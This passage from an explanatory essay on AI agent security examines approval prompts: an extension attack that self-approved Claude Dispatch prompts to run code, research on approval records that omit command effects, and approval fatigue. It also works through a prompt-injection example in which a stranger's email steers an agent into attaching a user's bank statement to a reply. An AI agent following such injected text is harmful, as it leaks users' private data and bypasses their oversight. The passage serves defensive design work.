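In a second attack, the extension also answered the approval prompts. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) describes a test by Forever Security that used Dispatch, a feature for sending tasks from a phone to Claude's desktop app. The prompts appeared on a web page that the extension controlled, so the extension could approve them and get code to run on the computer. According to the researchers, Anthropic accepted the report as valid, closed it as a duplicate of a problem it had already found, and said it would retire Dispatch.

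The account exclusion would not justify dismissing this attack. An extension that can change one website normally can't run programs on the user's computer, so it gained authority through the agent. To prevent this, the agent's maker has to show the approval prompt somewhere the requesting program can't reach. Windows did something similar in the Task Manager case, where malware could open a privileged window but not press its buttons.

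### What does an approval cover?

Even if Ana reads a prompt carefully and clicks the button herself, she may not know what she has approved. For instance, `npm run build` runs whatever the project's author has defined as "build". Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Approval Laundering*, measured how often the record of an approval leaves out something the command does.

They sorted effects into six classes: running a process, changing a file, changing environment settings, using the network, using a container, and using MCP. A record is complete if

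effects that occur ⊆ effects in the record

which means that the record may list effects that don't occur, but may not omit any that do. The researchers compared 111 approval records with what happened when the commands ran. They then asked how many gaps a reviewer could have filled with more information.

| What the reviewer has | Incomplete, of all 111 | Incomplete, of the 11 from real projects |
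|---|---|---|
| The fields in the approval record | 40 | 10 |
| Also general knowledge of such commands | 17 | 2 |
| Also the project's own scripts and settings | 13 | 0 |

In one of the real projects, a command to install packages also ran a setup script that changed files. An experienced developer would expect that, but a beginner might not.

The other 100 records came from test projects, so 40 in 111 is not the rate for everyday work. None of the 40 gaps met the researchers' full standard of proof, which requires evidence that someone approved the exact command and that the effects came from it. The classes are also broad, so "changes a file" could refer to a finished web page or to Ana's tax return.

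Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on any reviewer, human or machine, much like the one Buckley and Schroeder de Witt proved for models reading documents. If two commands look identical to the reviewer but only one should run, no rule can guarantee the right decision on both. Reading `npm run build` more carefully therefore doesn't help if the difference is in a script that the prompt doesn't show.

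They tried to fix this by predicting a command's effects from the project's files and adding them to the record before the decision. Across 17 workflows, this reduced the number of missing effects from 10 to 3. But their policy requested another approval in 17 of 18 cases, which would make approval fatigue worse. A more selective rule requested one in only 7 cases. However, there were seven cases where the command alone had not revealed every effect, and the rule requested no approval in two of them. Prediction can also fail against a deliberately written script. In a small separate test, a check based on prediction wrongly allowed two of five scripts that contacted a server.

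An approval's scope can also grow over time. In Claude Code's manual mode, users can allow a command "from then on", and that approval covers later runs even if the script behind the command has changed.

### The case for keeping people involved

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue that agents can't be secure without human decisions, mainly because a user's request seldom contains everything needed to judge an action. For example, "Fix this bug" doesn't specify which systems the agent may change, and a better model can't supply the missing information. They add that attackers, who can manipulate the agent, may also be able to manipulate a model that judges its actions. By contrast, when users write a rule or approve an action, they express their wishes directly, so no model has to infer them.

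Their last argument is based on existing products. Of the 21 they examined as of April 2026, 15 asked for approval during a task, and none relied on a model to check actions against the user's request.

They also consider the current approval process "broken". Users face too many prompts, and each "always allow" choice widens the agent's permissions. Only two of the 21 products offered any way to narrow them again.

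The argument from practice is out of date because it relied on no product doing what Auto mode now does. Users' approvals also seem unreliable, since testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands. Auto mode's classifier partly addresses the worry about manipulation because it never receives the stranger's text, but an attacker who steers the agent can still influence the commands the classifier receives.

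The argument about missing facts is much stronger, and progress in AI doesn't weaken it. But it supports asking Ana about things only she knows, such as whether she hired a plumber, rather than about every command. Wang and colleagues similarly want agents to go ahead with low-risk actions, ask about risky ones, and clear up ambiguities before starting work. They compare this with browser warnings about insecure connections, which most users once ignored. Researchers kept the warnings but made them simpler and less frequent, and more people heeded them.

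### Asking about fewer actions

UT Austin's lecture slides *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* recommend that an agent always ask the user before an action that sends something out or can't be undone. Reversible work in a sandbox can run without asking. A backup can restore a deleted file, but it can't undo the disclosure of a bank statement.

Suppose Ana asks her agent to answer last night's email, and one message leads it to attach her bank statement to a reply.

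| Step | Prompts if the agent asks about everything | Prompts if it asks only about outward or irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Read 30 messages | 30 | 0 |
| Open 10 documents | 10 | 0 |
| Save 12 draft replies | 12 | 0 |
| Send 12 replies | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 64 | 12 |

If the agent asks Ana to approve every action and sends the replies last, she has answered at least 52 prompts before she reaches the dangerous one. After that many prompts, the testers in Anthropic's study caught about 5% of dangerous commands. With 12 prompts, she would be closer to the 17% they caught early on, which is still poor.

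Ana could instead review all 12 replies on one page that shows every recipient and attachment and marks the people she has never written to. She would then have one decision to make, and the bank statement would stand out. Ordinary software has to build this page from the actual messages, because a steered agent could describe the statement as a calendar invitation.

If the system asks for approval only before outward actions, it must also be able to recognise them. `npm run build` looks local but may contact a server. If the command runs in a sandbox without network access, the system can ask when the script tries to connect and the destination is known. File edits are harder to classify, because Ana can reverse a change to her build script only if she notices it before running the script.

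Some actions may be too dangerous to allow even with the user's approval. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* requires the agent to get explicit permission before it enters potentially sensitive information, whatever mode the user has chosen. The agent may not make purchases or permanently delete anything, even with permission. This rule keeps a tired user from approving a fraudulent payment by mistake, but it also blocks payments the user wants to make, such as paying a plumber.

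### Does a click make the user responsible?

Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* tells users that they "remain responsible for all browser actions taken by Claude", including purchases and messages. There is a reasonable case for this, since Ana chose the agent, the task and the accounts it can use, and people who receive messages from her need someone to be accountable for what was sent. If a prompt shows her the plumber's name, account number and amount, and she confirms the payment, the maker can fairly treat the decision as hers.

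An agent's maker can't fairly treat the user's approval as the boundary if another program made the click, or if the command did something the prompt did not show. For example, the folder-trust dialog in the TrustFall case did not mention the servers that the user's approval would start.

Inattention is harder to judge, because Ana had the chance to read the prompt. But Anthropic's study found that people rarely notice a dangerous command after dozens of harmless ones. A maker that knows this and still relies on a long series of prompts should expect users to miss many dangerous commands, and it shares responsibility when they do.

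With automatic approval, the default in the browser agent's Cowork side panel, the user may not click to approve an action. Anthropic's classifier classifies each action as safe or unsafe, but according to the help page, the user is still responsible for the result. As with auto-accept-edits mode, it is fair to hold Ana responsible for mistakes in work she requested, but not for a message that was prompted by a stranger's email and that the classifier failed to block. Even if Ana agrees to bear the loss, that is not a good reason to reject a vulnerability report.
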